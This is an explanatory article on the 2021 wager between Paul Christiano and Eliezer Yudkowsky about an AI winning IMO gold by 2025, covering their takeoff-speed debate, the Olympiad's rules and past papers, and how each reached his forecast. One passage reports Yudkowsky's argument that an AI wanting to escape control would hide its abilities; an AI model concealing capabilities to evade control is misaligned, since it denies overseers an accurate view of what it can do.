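# The Christiano–Yudkowsky wager on an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025

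## Who made this wager, and what was it about?

In November 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers, gave different odds that an AI would reach gold-medal standard by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students. Christiano said 8% and Yudkowsky said at least 16%, so both thought it unlikely. Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). He promised Yudkowsky one "bit of epistemic credit", rather than money, if an AI reached the standard. This meant roughly that someone who had trusted the two men equally should then give Yudkowsky's judgement twice as much weight as Christiano's. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points out of 42, that year's gold threshold, and Christiano confirmed that the event had happened.

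Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky had been arguing about how sudden the arrival of powerful AI will be. An AI gold medal at the Olympiad was the one near-term event they could find to which they gave different probabilities.

### The two forecasters

Christiano led research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. By the time of the wager he had left and founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that he still heads. He had competed in the IMO in 2008. Since the wager he has worked for the US government on testing advanced models, and in September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, appointed him to its board.

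Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, according to the EA Forum's page of that name. Around the time of the wager he was its senior research fellow, and an older version of MIRI's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* page describes him as a decision theorist known for his writing on the long-term future of AI. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares, a colleague at MIRI, published the bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for the claim in its title.

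Christiano and Yudkowsky both take the danger from AI seriously. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. Two months later, in *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), he gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow down. In 2021 the two men disagreed about how AI would develop before it became dangerous, and how much of that development anyone would be able to see.

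### Takeoff, gradual and abrupt

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Christiano expects gradual progress, with slightly smaller advances before each large one, so earlier trends make it foreseeable. Yudkowsky expects abrupt progress, in which key abilities can arrive in jumps that earlier trends do not reveal. Many writers call the first "slow" or "soft" takeoff and the second "fast" or "hard" takeoff.

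Economic growth illustrates the difference. World output now doubles about every 25 years, growing just under 3% a year. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano predicted that there will be a complete four-year period in which output doubles before there is any one-year period in which it does. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. On this view, people would see an unprecedented boom in the years before very powerful AI, with machines taking over one kind of work after another and governments already alarmed. Yudkowsky expects people to notice very little in those years. In a published 2021 exchange with Christiano, he said that his main expectation was growth of 5% a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds".

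Christiano argues that if someone can build a remarkable machine this year, someone could probably have built a slightly worse one last year, which would still have been very valuable. Scott Alexander, who summarised the dispute in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), added historical examples that gradualists cite. Britain's economic output followed a smooth curve through the Industrial Revolution, and chess programs improved steadily for decades.

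Yudkowsky grants that precursors always exist, but he denies that a precursor with 95% of the technology has even 10% of the effect. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first aeroplane, but the prototypes were not just slightly slower aeroplanes. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, added little to earlier AI techniques but still broke the trend in how well computers played Go. He had two further reasons to expect the economic figures to stay steady. Regulation can keep a useful system off the market for years, and an AI that wants to escape control but cannot yet do so safely has a motive to hide what it can do.

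Yudkowsky's favourite example was the step from chimpanzees to humans, where a modest change in brains led to farming, mathematics and spaceflight. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for the ability to do science or invent tools, so a small change could release much unused potential. AI companies do select for usefulness, he argued, so they would already have found such easy gains. Alexander thought Christiano had the better of this exchange, at least in that the chimpanzee comparison should not count for much. But Christiano's reply depends on companies knowing which changes will make a system more useful, and Yudkowsky's point about AlphaGo is that the strength of Go programs still jumped even though people had been trying hard to improve them.

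Christiano expected a gradual takeoff, but he argued that a slower takeoff implies larger effects sooner, because weaker systems will already be changing the world before superintelligence arrives. Yudkowsky thought this framing was disingenuous. Their disagreement was one of degree, since Christiano himself gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

The practical stakes are still large. If progress is gradual, people can test systems a little below human level, learn from the failures and win government support. If it is abrupt, the methods for keeping the first very powerful system safe have to be ready beforehand, without trial and error on similar systems.

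### The Olympiad

The IMO began in Romania in 1959 with seven countries, and by the IMO's count more than 110 now take part. Each sends up to six contestants, all under 20 and none yet at university. They sit two papers on consecutive days, each with three problems to solve in four and a half hours. The IMO's *General Regulations* allow only writing and drawing instruments, so contestants work without calculators, books or computers.

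Contestants must write proofs, and a correct final number without an argument earns little credit. Each problem is scored in whole points from 0 to 7, for a maximum total of 42, and partial progress can earn points. The host country provides markers from around the world, who agree each score with the contestant's team leaders. They follow a scheme approved in advance by the Jury, which consists of all the team leaders.

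After the marking is over, the Jury chooses the cutoffs so that about half the contestants get a medal, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3. Gold therefore goes to about one contestant in twelve. The share varies a little because everyone on the same score gets the same medal. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported that 67 of 630 contestants, about 11%, won gold in 2025. The gold cutoff is lower when the paper is hard and higher when it is easy. In 2025 it was 35 points, equal to complete solutions to five of the six problems.

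The problems come from four fields. Algebra covers equations, inequalities and finding which functions satisfy a given rule. Combinatorics deals with counting, arrangements, games and strategies. Geometry is mostly about triangles and circles, and number theory is about whole numbers, often divisibility and primes. The problems are hard because solvers have to find the right idea, but none requires university mathematics or even calculus.

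The fifth problem of 1987, the example in Quanta Magazine's *At the Math Olympiad, Computers Prepare to Go for the Gold* (2020), shows what that means. The task is to prove that, for any whole number n from 3 upwards, n points can be placed in the plane so that the distance between any two is irrational (not a ratio of whole numbers) and any three form a genuine triangle with a rational area. One solution puts the points on a parabola, at (1, 1), (2, 4), (3, 9), ..., (n, n²). No straight line meets a parabola three times, so any three points form a triangle. The corners have whole-number coordinates, so the area is a whole number or half of one. The distance between (a, a²) and (b, b²) is |a − b| × √(1 + (a + b)²), and one more than a positive perfect square is never a perfect square, so the root is irrational. A strong student can check this proof in a minute but might work on the problem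 for two hours without thinking of a parabola.

Each day's paper runs from easier to harder. The IMO gives the planned order of difficulty across both days as 1, 4, 2, 5, 3, 6, so problems 3 and 6 are meant to be the hardest. The Jury judges difficulty for human contestants, before anyone has sat the paper. A problem that is hard for a teenager can be easy for a computer, especially in geometry, where software can often replace an ingenious construction with a long calculation.

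### Formal proofs and the Grand Challenge

The parabola argument is a natural-language proof, written in ordinary mathematical prose that a person has to read and mark. A formal proof is written in a language that lets a computer check every step, such as Lean, which Leonardo de Moura first released in 2013 while at Microsoft. The formal version would be longer. A human marker will accept without comment that one more than a positive perfect square is not a perfect square, but a Lean proof must either cite a library theorem or give the reason, which is that k² + 1 lies strictly between k² and (k + 1)².

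The extra labour makes it possible to be certain that a proof is correct. A language model trained on ordinary text can write a persuasive but flawed proof, and finding the flaw takes an expert, whereas Lean automatically accepts or rejects a formal proof. Developers can also use Lean's verdict as a training signal, as Nature Asia noted in describing AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that learned to prove theorems in Lean by trial and error. But the problem must first be translated into Lean, which takes skill. The systems that reached gold in 2025 wrote their proofs in natural language, although in 2021 many people had expected an AI gold medal to come through formal proof.

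The best-known target for the formal approach was the IMO Grand Challenge, a public challenge to build an AI that wins IMO gold. De Moura (2019) announced it in *IMO Grand Challenge*, posted on the Lean community's chat forum that September. Asked about a reward, he offered glory and "7 digit salaries", with a smiley. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who won IMO gold in 1987 and later joined the project, wrote in the same thread that he had laughed when the question came up at a conference that April. He had since become less dismissive. He still called gold a very lofty ambition, but he would not be surprised if Lean could solve the occasional problem.

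Under the rules on the IMO Grand Challenge page, the AI would receive each problem in Lean and have to return a proof that Lean could check within ten minutes, about the time a human judge needs for a script. Like the contestants, it would have four and a half hours for each set of three problems. It could use any amount of hardware but not the internet. Its makers would have to release it as open-source software, in an easily reproducible form, before the first day of the contest. To win, it would need enough points for a gold medal that year.

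The AI could earn no partial credit, so it would score either 0 or 7 on each problem and its total would always be a multiple of 7. If the gold threshold were 29, a student could reach it with four complete solutions and one point on a fifth problem, while the AI would need five complete solutions.

The page described the rules as a preliminary proposal. In May 2021, after a round of questions about the details, Rute (2021) concluded on the Lean community's forum that the heart of the challenge was just the question of whether a computer could win IMO gold. The technology was also a long way off. In September 2020 de Moura told Quanta that if Lean entered that year's contest "we'd probably get a zero".

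In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky based their forecasts on the challenge as it then stood, keeping its time limits. Yudkowsky objected to the open-source rule as soon as he read it, because a company with a system capable of gold would fail this test of AI's abilities if it kept the system private.

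## How did a debate about the pace of AI progress come to turn on a mathematics contest?

On 14 September 2021, Yudkowsky spent several hours typing objections to Christiano's essay *Takeoff Speeds* into a Discord chat. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, had asked for his response. Christiano joined late that evening, and the two argued until after midnight. MIRI posted the transcript on its blog on 22 November (MIRI, 2021), and it also appeared on the EA Forum as *Yudkowsky and Christiano discuss "Takeoff Speeds"* (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). The two continued the discussion through the autumn, at times with Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress. According to MIRI's index of the series, their last exchange was at the end of November.

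Christiano's first message that night was an offer to bet. In his comments Yudkowsky had written that people who found the essay convincing were the sort who got "caught flatfooted" by AlphaGo, by the language model GPT-3 and by AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Christiano thought this was untrue of him. He said that GPT-3 was closer to what he had expected than to what Yudkowsky had, and that anyone who claims events have proved him right ought to have forecast something beforehand. He also distrusted his own memory. He was constantly noticing evidence for Yudkowsky's view, and more evidence against it, and he thought only forecasts made in advance could show whether he was counting fairly.

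### Trends and crowded fields

Christiano bases his case on measurable rates of progress. He expects AI to become steadily more useful in any given field, match people, and then surpass them at about the speed it was already improving. He applies this to AI research too, and expects AI to eventually double the pace of the whole field. The first doubling would take about a year, the next perhaps six months, and the one after that three. That is fast, but people would see it happening. He sees no reason why AI would overtake human researchers only once it could double its abilities in ten seconds. If one system could improve itself beyond all control in a day, a system years earlier could have done so in a month, and would have got there first.

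All this assumes a smooth curve, which Christiano expected mainly because of how much money would be spent on AI. Easy gains remain only where few people have looked. He estimated that in 2021 the world spent around $10 billion a year on AI research and around $100 billion on research into computer hardware, and he expected the total to be in the trillions by the time AI was close to automating its own development. To break from the curve, a small team would then have to find a trick that an enormous, well-paid industry had missed. He said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if spending jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

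In the November conversation published as "Christiano and Yudkowsky", Christiano reduced his argument to two rules. Giant jumps are surprising on problems where many people are making slow, steady progress, and many people will work on a problem that is worth a lot of money. He thought both rules usually hold, so his best guess was that they would hold for powerful AI.

Yudkowsky denied that smooth inputs have to give smooth results. In a nuclear reactor, one of his examples, the reaction dies away if each fission sets off 0.999 further fissions on average, but keeps growing if each sets off 1.001. AI that improves AI might cross a similar threshold. A mediocre self-improver would still come before a great one, as Christiano said, but perhaps by only a month or an hour.

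Yudkowsky was just as sceptical of Christiano's argument about the crowded field. He argued that it left no room for what the investor Peter Thiel calls secrets, things that somebody could find out but that hardly anyone has noticed. The Wright brothers spent a tiny fraction of what the world was investing in transport. When DeepMind built AlphaGo, many companies were putting billions into better software, but nobody else had about fifteen people and a large company's chips working on a similar system. So a trillion dollars could go into AI and the decisive prototype could still come from outside the main areas of investment. Yudkowsky accepted that powerful AI might come from the most heavily funded work, but he wanted Christiano to explain how he could know that it would.

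### Was AlphaGo a jump?

AlphaGo was Yudkowsky's best recent case of a broken trend, so a week later Christiano went through the numbers. Go players measure a gap in strength by the number of stones the weaker player needs as a head start for an even game. Programs had gained about one stone a year from 1980, and by 2012 the best were at the level of a good amateur. The AlphaGo that first beat a professional, about four years later, was four or five stones stronger, and extra computing power explained one of those stones. On these figures, AlphaGo was roughly on trend.

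Christiano first estimated that AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, was about five years ahead of the trend. He then recalculated using Elo points, a rating scale in which the gap between two players predicts how often the stronger one wins. By DeepMind's figures, the program was some 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. Progress had previously been about 200 points a year, so the field had made sixteen years of progress in five. After allowing for more powerful hardware and a rating method that overstates the strength of the best programs, he settled on about ten years ahead of the trend, which he agreed was "just a lot bigger than 5".

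Yudkowsky distrusted the measure. Going from strong amateur to top professional in four years seemed to him a huge leap, and people looking back can usually find a scale on which a surprise looks predictable. Christiano replied that the graph he was using dated from before AlphaGo. That is a good defense of the graph, but it doesn't explain the ten-year gap, for which he relied on his rule about crowded fields. Individual programmers and small groups had worked on computer Go until a large laboratory took it up, so by that rule people should have expected a jump.

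If he is right about that, AlphaGo shows little about fields where thousands of people are already competing. His argument then also depends on the claim that powerful AI will come out of such a field, which Yudkowsky disputed. Yudkowsky had not predicted AlphaGo either. He recalled that superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, gave it a 20% chance against the champion Lee Sedol, and that he had not disagreed. His view implied that some trends would break, but it did not lead him to expect in 2015 that Go would be one of them.

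The same disagreement came up in a later conversation between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, this time about the Wright brothers. Cotra explained Christiano's position by distinguishing between what people had and hadn't been trying to improve. Almost nobody had been working on how high a machine could fly, so the altitude record could jump suddenly. Many people had been working on the cost of travelling a mile, and the first flight didn't change that cost. On this view, AI had already had its equivalent of the first flight. Yudkowsky thought this reasoning relied on hindsight. He thought the aeroplane had simply flown one day, and that nobody living at the time could have got far in predicting it from a grand theory of transport.

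### The bets that failed

Christiano let Yudkowsky choose the subject of the bet. He was willing to bet on benchmark scores, wages, the size of industries, income from language models or when robots would manage particular tasks. But the sensible way to forecast the next three years is to extend current trends, and both men would do that. Yudkowsky imagined an exchange in which he said that the time AI takes to go from matching people to far surpassing them was getting shorter, and Christiano offered to bet that it would keep getting shorter. Yudkowsky would object that this was his own trend and Christiano could not claim it, and they would fail to agree on a bet.

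A defender of Yudkowsky later compared him to someone who knows from physics that people will one day send a probe to the Moon, without necessarily knowing what rockets will be able to do in five years. This is a fair defence of declining to bet, but a weaker answer to Christiano's complaint, which was that Yudkowsky claimed a better record than the people he declined to bet with.

Cotra suggested that they pick a number of benchmarks and bet on how many would break upwards from their trends within two or three years, so that Yudkowsky would not have to say which. This would have tested what he believed, and he agreed with it in principle, but it did not lead to a bet. He doubted that they could settle what counted as a break. He also thought that a benchmark with an established trend was likely to stay on it, partly because developers aim at the benchmark.

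Money would normally have been the easiest measure, since Christiano judged an advance's importance largely by its economic value. But Yudkowsky thought that, because of regulation, an AI could be close to ending the world without having earned much. They looked for a bet on Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. Christiano guessed that its income would start below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or if programmers everywhere adopted it within two, and he might take the side of "literally anything else but that". Christiano also forecast that the chip maker Nvidia would lose ground to other companies exposed to AI, but Yudkowsky had no opposing forecast.

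Early in November, Yudkowsky thought he had found a clear counterexample. A program called EfficientZero had learned to play Atari video games from only 100,000 frames, and by one estimate the best comparable version of DeepMind's MuZero would have needed four times as many. Christiano answered that progress on this test had been about fourfold and then twofold in the two previous years, and that few people were working on it. He said he might have given a jump like this a 10% chance. Yudkowsky replied that the last step to powerful AI might also be something few people had worked on.

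Christiano said that a big commercial application would shake his view if it came from a clever insight in an uncrowded field. For example, he would have been very surprised if the Atari result had turned out to be the crucial ingredient that made robots work. But neither man could name an event of that kind that they expected soon and would give different odds on.

### The growth bet

Christiano's prediction about the world economy was the clearest difference between them. On the first night he proposed betting on 10% growth in a single year before any catastrophe, which he thought very likely. Yudkowsky pointed out that an economy recovering from a pandemic can grow by 10% on paper. He also said that if AI did produce such growth, he would feel fairly good about agreeing that Christiano's forecast was starting to come true. But "you don't get to win until doom", Christiano told him, because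 if growth stayed ordinary, Christiano could always say that the boom was still to come.

The idea came back in the comments under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Yudkowsky recalled there that he had gone through several events which Christiano thought possible and which seemed to him likelier in Christiano's world than in his own:

- the world economy doubling within some four-year period before the world ends
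- programmers of ordinary ability earning $10 million a year
- somebody spending $10 trillion on training one AI model

Christiano did not really hold two of these views. He never expected many programmers to earn $10 million. In September he had estimated that the whole project of building transformative AI, including chips and data centres, would cost around $10 trillion, but he did not expect anyone to spend that much on one model until after people had faced the main danger. He thought a more useful disagreement would have been over whether anyone would soon spend $1 billion on a training run.

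Christiano made a definite offer on economic growth. He gave a 25% chance that before 2045 there would be four consecutive years with real growth above 10% in each, under accounting that both men found plausible. The growth also had to feel to both of them like the effect of automation, not of something like a recovery from a pandemic. Four years at 10% compound to about 46%, well short of the doubling he had predicted in 2018. Yudkowsky would win once the end of the world looked too close for four such years to fit in, for example if growth reached 50% in one year after less than 10% the year before. Christiano called the terms "kind of unsatisfying", with good reason. For Yudkowsky to win, the two men would have to agree that the world was nearly over, when he could do very little with his winnings. A later deadline would have raised Christiano's probability but made it even harder for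 Yudkowsky to win.

Other people have since been able to bet on growth. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out terms agreed that August by the philosopher William MacAskill and two others, who staked $60,000, and the economist Benjamin Moll and a partner, who staked $240,000. MacAskill's side wins if real American output per head grows by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. Growth is measured from the previous peak, which deals with Yudkowsky's worry about recoveries. At these odds, the bet makes sense for MacAskill's side if they think the probability of such growth is above 20%. The two sides could make this bet because both expect someone to be alive in 2034 to collect. Yudkowsky could not count on that, given how he expected things to end.

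### The comment thread

The Olympiad had already come up on 21 September, when Christiano offered to say how long AI would take to go from the level of a median high school student to that of an IMO medallist, so that Yudkowsky could bet against his number. Yudkowsky said "possibly", but worried that they would both end up consulting the same trend, and the conversation moved on.

After MIRI published the transcript, Christiano and Yudkowsky went on arguing in the comments on LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place. Each asked the other for bold predictions. Christiano complained that his all felt boring to him, but he listed some anyway. One was that developers would train powerful systems mainly by having them imitate people, and he mentioned in passing that he expected this to work better than theorem proving. Yudkowsky replied that he might be more optimistic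 than Christiano about theorem proving, at least as a source of impressive demonstrations that made no money. He asked whether there was anything Christiano thought theorem proving should not be able to do in the next five years.

Christiano said that the IMO Grand Challenge was "significantly more than 5 years away". His middle guess was that in five years programs would solve about a tenth of the problems, excluding geometry and one kind of inequality, on the shortlist from which the Jury chooses the paper. Yudkowsky suspected that the field needed one more idea, as computer Go had before AlphaGo combined neural networks with a search through possible moves. He would "not be surprised at all" by shocking headlines about theorem proving in 2023 and the IMO challenge being solved in 2024. He asked whether Christiano would admit that this went against his view, because he could imagine Christiano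 explaining afterwards that the earlier models had been small and cheap, so of course a much bigger one had done it.

A reader then pointed out that Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, gave the challenge about an 8% chance of being met by 2025, with a median date of 2039. The reader thought it would make a great bet because the terms already existed. Yudkowsky replied, "My probability is at least 16%". He had done no research, and said he would have to look into things before he could say how much higher it was. He later said that he had been handed a Metaculus forecast and had doubled it, without making any claim about where Christiano stood. Christiano, asked about 2024, had put the chance at around 1%, a figure he later revised several times.

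After two months of trying, Christiano and Yudkowsky found a disagreement, largely because of the subject. A proof needs neither a regulator's approval nor a market, so Yudkowsky's usual reason for expecting impressive technology to have no visible effect did not apply. The contest is held every year, so it could settle a bet well before anyone expected the world to end. Most importantly, there was no trend for both men to extend. Theorem proving had attracted little investment, and Christiano said he was relying on intuition because there were hardly any benchmarks from which to extrapolate. This made the question easier to bet on, but it also made it very different from the crowded, expensive fields that his theory was about.

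In the same thread, Yudkowsky wrote that very large increases in economic output would be an early sign in favor of Christiano's view, and that a quick success at the IMO would be an early sign in favor of his own. He called this a "pretty bare portfolio" but a start in both directions. Christiano accepted the bet but not quite the description. He replied that an IMO gold could easily come well before AI had a massive effect on the economy, and that it would surprise him only if it came within the next three years.

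## Why did Christiano say 8% and Yudkowsky 16%?

Christiano raised his estimate from about 1% to 8% within a week, mostly because he looked up old Olympiad papers. Yudkowsky got 16% by doubling the 8% he had seen on Metaculus, and he did not revise it. He had reasons for thinking that sceptics are too confident, but never used them to calculate a probability.

### From 1% to 4%

Christiano first gave a figure for 2024, the year Yudkowsky had mentioned. He said that an AI meeting the IMO Grand Challenge by then would surprise him "at something like the 1% level", or perhaps even more. He agreed that theorem proving had plenty of easy improvements left and that a laboratory could multiply its spending many times over, but he didn't expect this to be enough for gold.

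The size of the gap made Yudkowsky nervous. He wrote that hearing 1% from Christiano had probably pulled his own estimate down a little, but that they ought to compare the numbers they had reached independently. He also wanted Christiano's reasons, because he couldn't tell which part of Christiano's thinking ruled out one shocking headline about theorem proving and then another a year later. He asked how far past 2024 the deadline would have to be for Christiano's estimate to reach 5%.

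Christiano thought a bit more, still without looking at any papers, and raised his estimate for 2024 to perhaps 2%. For the end of 2025 he said less than 4%. He said he was relying on a general sense of what is and isn't surprising. By that standard he had not found AlphaGo or GPT-3 very surprising, and he thought that few things happen that surprise him as much as an early IMO gold would.

When Cotra suggested that Christiano say which medal he meant, he specified gold. He guessed that ordinary programming, without neural networks, could solve 5–10% of Olympiad problems. With a fairly serious effort and modest progress in AI, he would not be surprised by 20–40%, or at most two or three problems out of six. He remembered that bronze usually took three complete solutions and gold five. He could therefore imagine a system on the edge of bronze by 2025, but gold required two more solutions,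 and the problems get harder very quickly.

Christiano was relying on his memories of competing in 2008. He then looked at a few recent papers and found that he had badly underestimated how often four solutions are enough for gold. He had expected every year to look impossible for a machine, but 2012 and 2015 did not.

### Ten past papers

Christiano next went through the papers from 2011 to 2020. For each one he imagined "a very impressive automated theorem prover" and judged whether it could have won gold. An AI would earn no partial credit under the challenge's rules, so he counted only complete solutions.

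| Year | Solutions needed for gold | Christiano's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 4 | Seems possible: brute force might work on both 3 and 6 |
| 2012 | 4 | Tough but possible: 3 and 6 look hard, but it can miss both |
| 2013 | 5 | Probably not: 6 looks hard and 2 very hard |
| 2014 | 5 | Probably not: likely to miss 6 and one of 2 and 5 |
| 2015 | 4 | Seems possible: 6 is probably hard, 3 is about 50-50 |
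| 2016 | 5 | Probably not: 3 and 6 look hard, and it could well fail on 2 and 5 |
| 2017 | 4 | Tough but possible: 3 looks out of reach, 6 hard, 5 perhaps hard |
| 2018 | 5 | Tough but possible: 3 is easier for a machine than for a person |
| 2019 | 5 | Tough but possible: 3 seems hard, 5 might be |
| 2020 | 5 | Unlikely: probably can't solve 3 or 6, and might slip on 4 or 5 |

He could imagine a machine winning gold in two of the ten years, and found four others tough but possible and the remaining four unlikely. His judgements closely follow the gold threshold, since all four unlikely years needed five solutions and both promising years needed four. In 2014 and 2016 the threshold was 29 points, so a machine with four perfect solutions would have missed gold by one point. *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later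 found that four full solutions were enough in three of ten years.

### The 2015 paper

Gold looked winnable in 2015, for example, because the threshold was 26 points and a machine could have missed two problems and still scored 28.

The first problem was an easy combinatorics problem about sets of points in the plane. The second asked for every triple of positive whole numbers a, b and c for which ab − c, bc − a and ca − b are all powers of 2. A computer can find the triples almost instantly. One of them is (3, 5, 7), which gives 8, 32 and 16. The hard part is proving that there are no others, which people do by splitting the problem into many cases and eliminating them one at a time. This is tedious for a student in an exam, but tedium is not an obstacle for a machine.

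The third and fourth problems were geometry. If the solver gives the points coordinates, each condition becomes a polynomial equation, and software can work out whether the conclusion follows. Contestants call this kind of calculation "bashing", and it can take hours by hand.

The fifth problem asked for every function f that satisfies

f(x + f(x + y)) + f(xy) = x + f(x + y) + y·f(x)

for all real numbers x and y. The usual approach is to substitute special values, such as x = 0 or y = 1, and combine the results until only a few functions remain. Here they are f(x) = x and f(x) = 2 − x. A program can try a great many substitutions.

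The sixth problem, about an infinite sequence of whole numbers between 1 and 2015, has no such starting point. The best-known solution treats the numbers as the heights of a juggler's throws and counts the balls in the air. The solver has to come up with this idea, since nothing in the wording suggests juggling.

Christiano expected a machine to fail on problem 6 and gave it even odds on problem 3, so it would need to solve the other four. A commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* was more optimistic. He had won a high silver medal at the 2016 IMO and had recently served on the jury of the Romanian Master of Mathematics, which he described as a harder version of the IMO. He argued that a specialised program might solve the first five problems, for 35 points, while being nowhere near solving the sixth. Christiano agreed that the 2015 paper suited a machine, but he thought most papers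 would still contain too many problems beyond its reach.

### From 4% to 8%

Christiano wrote that the review was "much easier than I expected", and he felt bad about his 4%. He counted two winnable years in ten but set his estimate lower, because even in a good year the prover would have to be surprisingly strong. He took off another 25–50% because the prover would also need to get a solvable paper.

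Repeated attempts pushed Christiano's estimate up again, because an AI had to succeed at only one of the four contests between 2022 and 2025. He thought it fairly likely that a serious attempt by DeepMind or OpenAI could earn an honourable mention, which goes to contestants who miss a medal but solve one problem completely, with a reasonable chance of bronze. The publicity might then persuade the company to put in much more effort and wait for an easy paper. He also admitted that other people in the effective altruism community kept giving higher estimates, which had probably raised his own.

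Christiano also realized from the review that he had been forecasting the wrong event. He was confident that the hardest problems, especially ones with no standard method, would be very hard for machines. Human contestants who solve those problems tend to win gold, but a machine might win gold in a lucky year by solving only the mechanical problems. He therefore kept 4% for an AI solving the hardest problem, chosen by a fixed rule, at any of the four contests, and went up to "maybe" 8% for gold.

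Years later, in a comment on the Manifold prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, he said his main concern had been a fairly traditional theorem prover, such as OpenAI's GPT-f, winning gold in a year with a gold threshold of 28 or lower. He had thought an AI was more likely to manage problems 1 and 4, geometry, inequalities in three variables, functional equations like the one above, and equations in whole numbers. He estimated that this would be enough for gold in 10–20% of years.

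At those rates, a prover ready for all four contests would have had a 34–59% chance of meeting at least one suitable paper. A prover finished just before the 2025 contest would have had only a 10–20% chance. So Christiano could forecast 8% for gold and still see a fair chance that someone would build such a system and then be unlucky with the papers. This fits his February 2022 estimate of perhaps 20% for bronze or silver, though he said he had hardly thought about it.

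News about AI had almost no effect on the forecasts. When someone in the thread asked about DeepMind's new work on using neural networks to help research mathematicians, Christiano said it wasn't surprising in any of the ways that a good IMO result would be. In February 2022 OpenAI announced a prover that had solved two IMO problems. Christiano responded by publishing the two forecasts and said he didn't plan to change his own again. In 2025 he attributed his early numbers largely to overestimating how hard tasks are in a field he knew well.

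### "Nope Vision"

Yudkowsky's case was partly about theorem proving. He suspected that the field was one idea short, as computer Go had been before AlphaGo, and said the idea might already be in one of a thousand papers he hadn't read. He also thought the field had a lot of untapped potential if more people worked on it, because the existing methods seemed a bit odd to him. He had not looked at any measurements of progress. If a smooth trend ruled out gold within five years, he said, he would lower his estimate, though by much less than he imagined Christiano would.

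The other part was about forecasting in general. Yudkowsky asked Christiano about the range of his "Nope Vision", or how many years ahead he could reliably say that something would not happen. Sceptics often say that some achievement won't come in the next ten years, and they are usually right for a while, because most years are not the year it arrives. But Yudkowsky thought that they keep saying it until about two years beforehand, if they get any warning at all.

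Yudkowsky's evidence came from once asking a gathering of prominent AI researchers to name the least impressive thing that definitely could not be done within two years. They were silent until one named Winograd schemas, sentences where the reader needs common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. The researcher was only just right, because AI systems reached the stated level the year after the two years were up.

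Yudkowsky concluded that nobody can see more than about two years ahead, except in the clearest cases. To test whether Christiano could do better, Yudkowsky suggested asking him again at the end of 2022, and every year after, whether the IMO challenge might now be within four years. A forecaster with four years of Nope Vision should stop saying "not for four years" more than four years before the event. One who kept saying it until the event would have had no foresight, even though most of his statements were true.

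One story about a room of researchers is weak evidence for a general limit on what researchers can rule out, and even if the limit exists, it does not lead to 16%. The 2025 Olympiad was more than three and a half years away, so if Yudkowsky was right, nobody could justify putting the probability of gold close to zero. That is a good objection to 1% but a much weaker one to 8%, and it supports 30% as well as it supports 16%.

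Christiano replied that how far ahead he stayed pessimistic depended on how long and how reliable a trend he could extend. He looked four years ahead here, which was relatively short for him, because theorem proving had attracted so little money that a laboratory could still increase its computing power by several orders of magnitude. He would look further ahead for a mature technology. He said he would become less confident as results came closer to the challenge. He might become much more confident if somebody raised spending from $1 million to $1 billion, made the easy improvements and still fell well short, because further progress would then be easier to predict.

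He named in advance what would change his mind, which answers the charge that he would say "not for four years" forever. By his own standard, though, he had little basis for confidence about the IMO. He was also trying to ignore whatever he knew about the laboratories' plans, and he pointed out that nobody had any particular reason to trust him to do so.

### Why not a bet at even odds?

Both men thought the event unlikely. One reader thought the bet would look much better if it concerned something Yudkowsky considered well over 50% likely and Christiano considered less than 50% likely. Instead of a gold medal, the test could be whether an AI reached a certain rank among the contestants. Each man would write down how well he expected the best AI of 2025 to do, and they would pick the rank they disagreed about most.

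Yudkowsky said it would be "hella difficult" to find anything that he thought 75% likely within five years and Christiano thought 25% likely, because it was already hard to find things above 75% that weren't obvious to everybody.

Another reader explained that the suggestion would not work because it assumes that anyone who gives 16% to huge progress must give more than 50% to smaller but still meaningful progress. That makes sense if progress is gradual, since a system would reach bronze and silver before gold. Yudkowsky's expectations were flatter, so he could give 16% to gold and not much more to bronze. If progress depends on a missing idea, theorem provers barely improve without it, and with it they may go past bronze and silver in one jump.

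Christiano had the same difference in mind when he proposed two side bets. If an AI did win gold, he thought there was only about a 20% chance that it would solve all six problems. He guessed that Yudkowsky would say at least 50%, because Yudkowsky was more likely to expect a leap past human level. Christiano also thought he could name, with 50% confidence, a fairly narrow class of methods that any AI able to solve three or more problems would use, and he assumed Yudkowsky's guesses would be spread much more widely. Neither proposal became part of the wager.

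A forecaster like Yudkowsky can expect plenty of surprises without being able to say which ones. If he gives a 16% chance to a breakthrough in each of six unrelated fields, he should be about 65% confident that at least one will happen, even though he expects to lose a bet on any particular one. Over many such bets he should win about one in six if 16% is right, but he and Christiano had only one bet.

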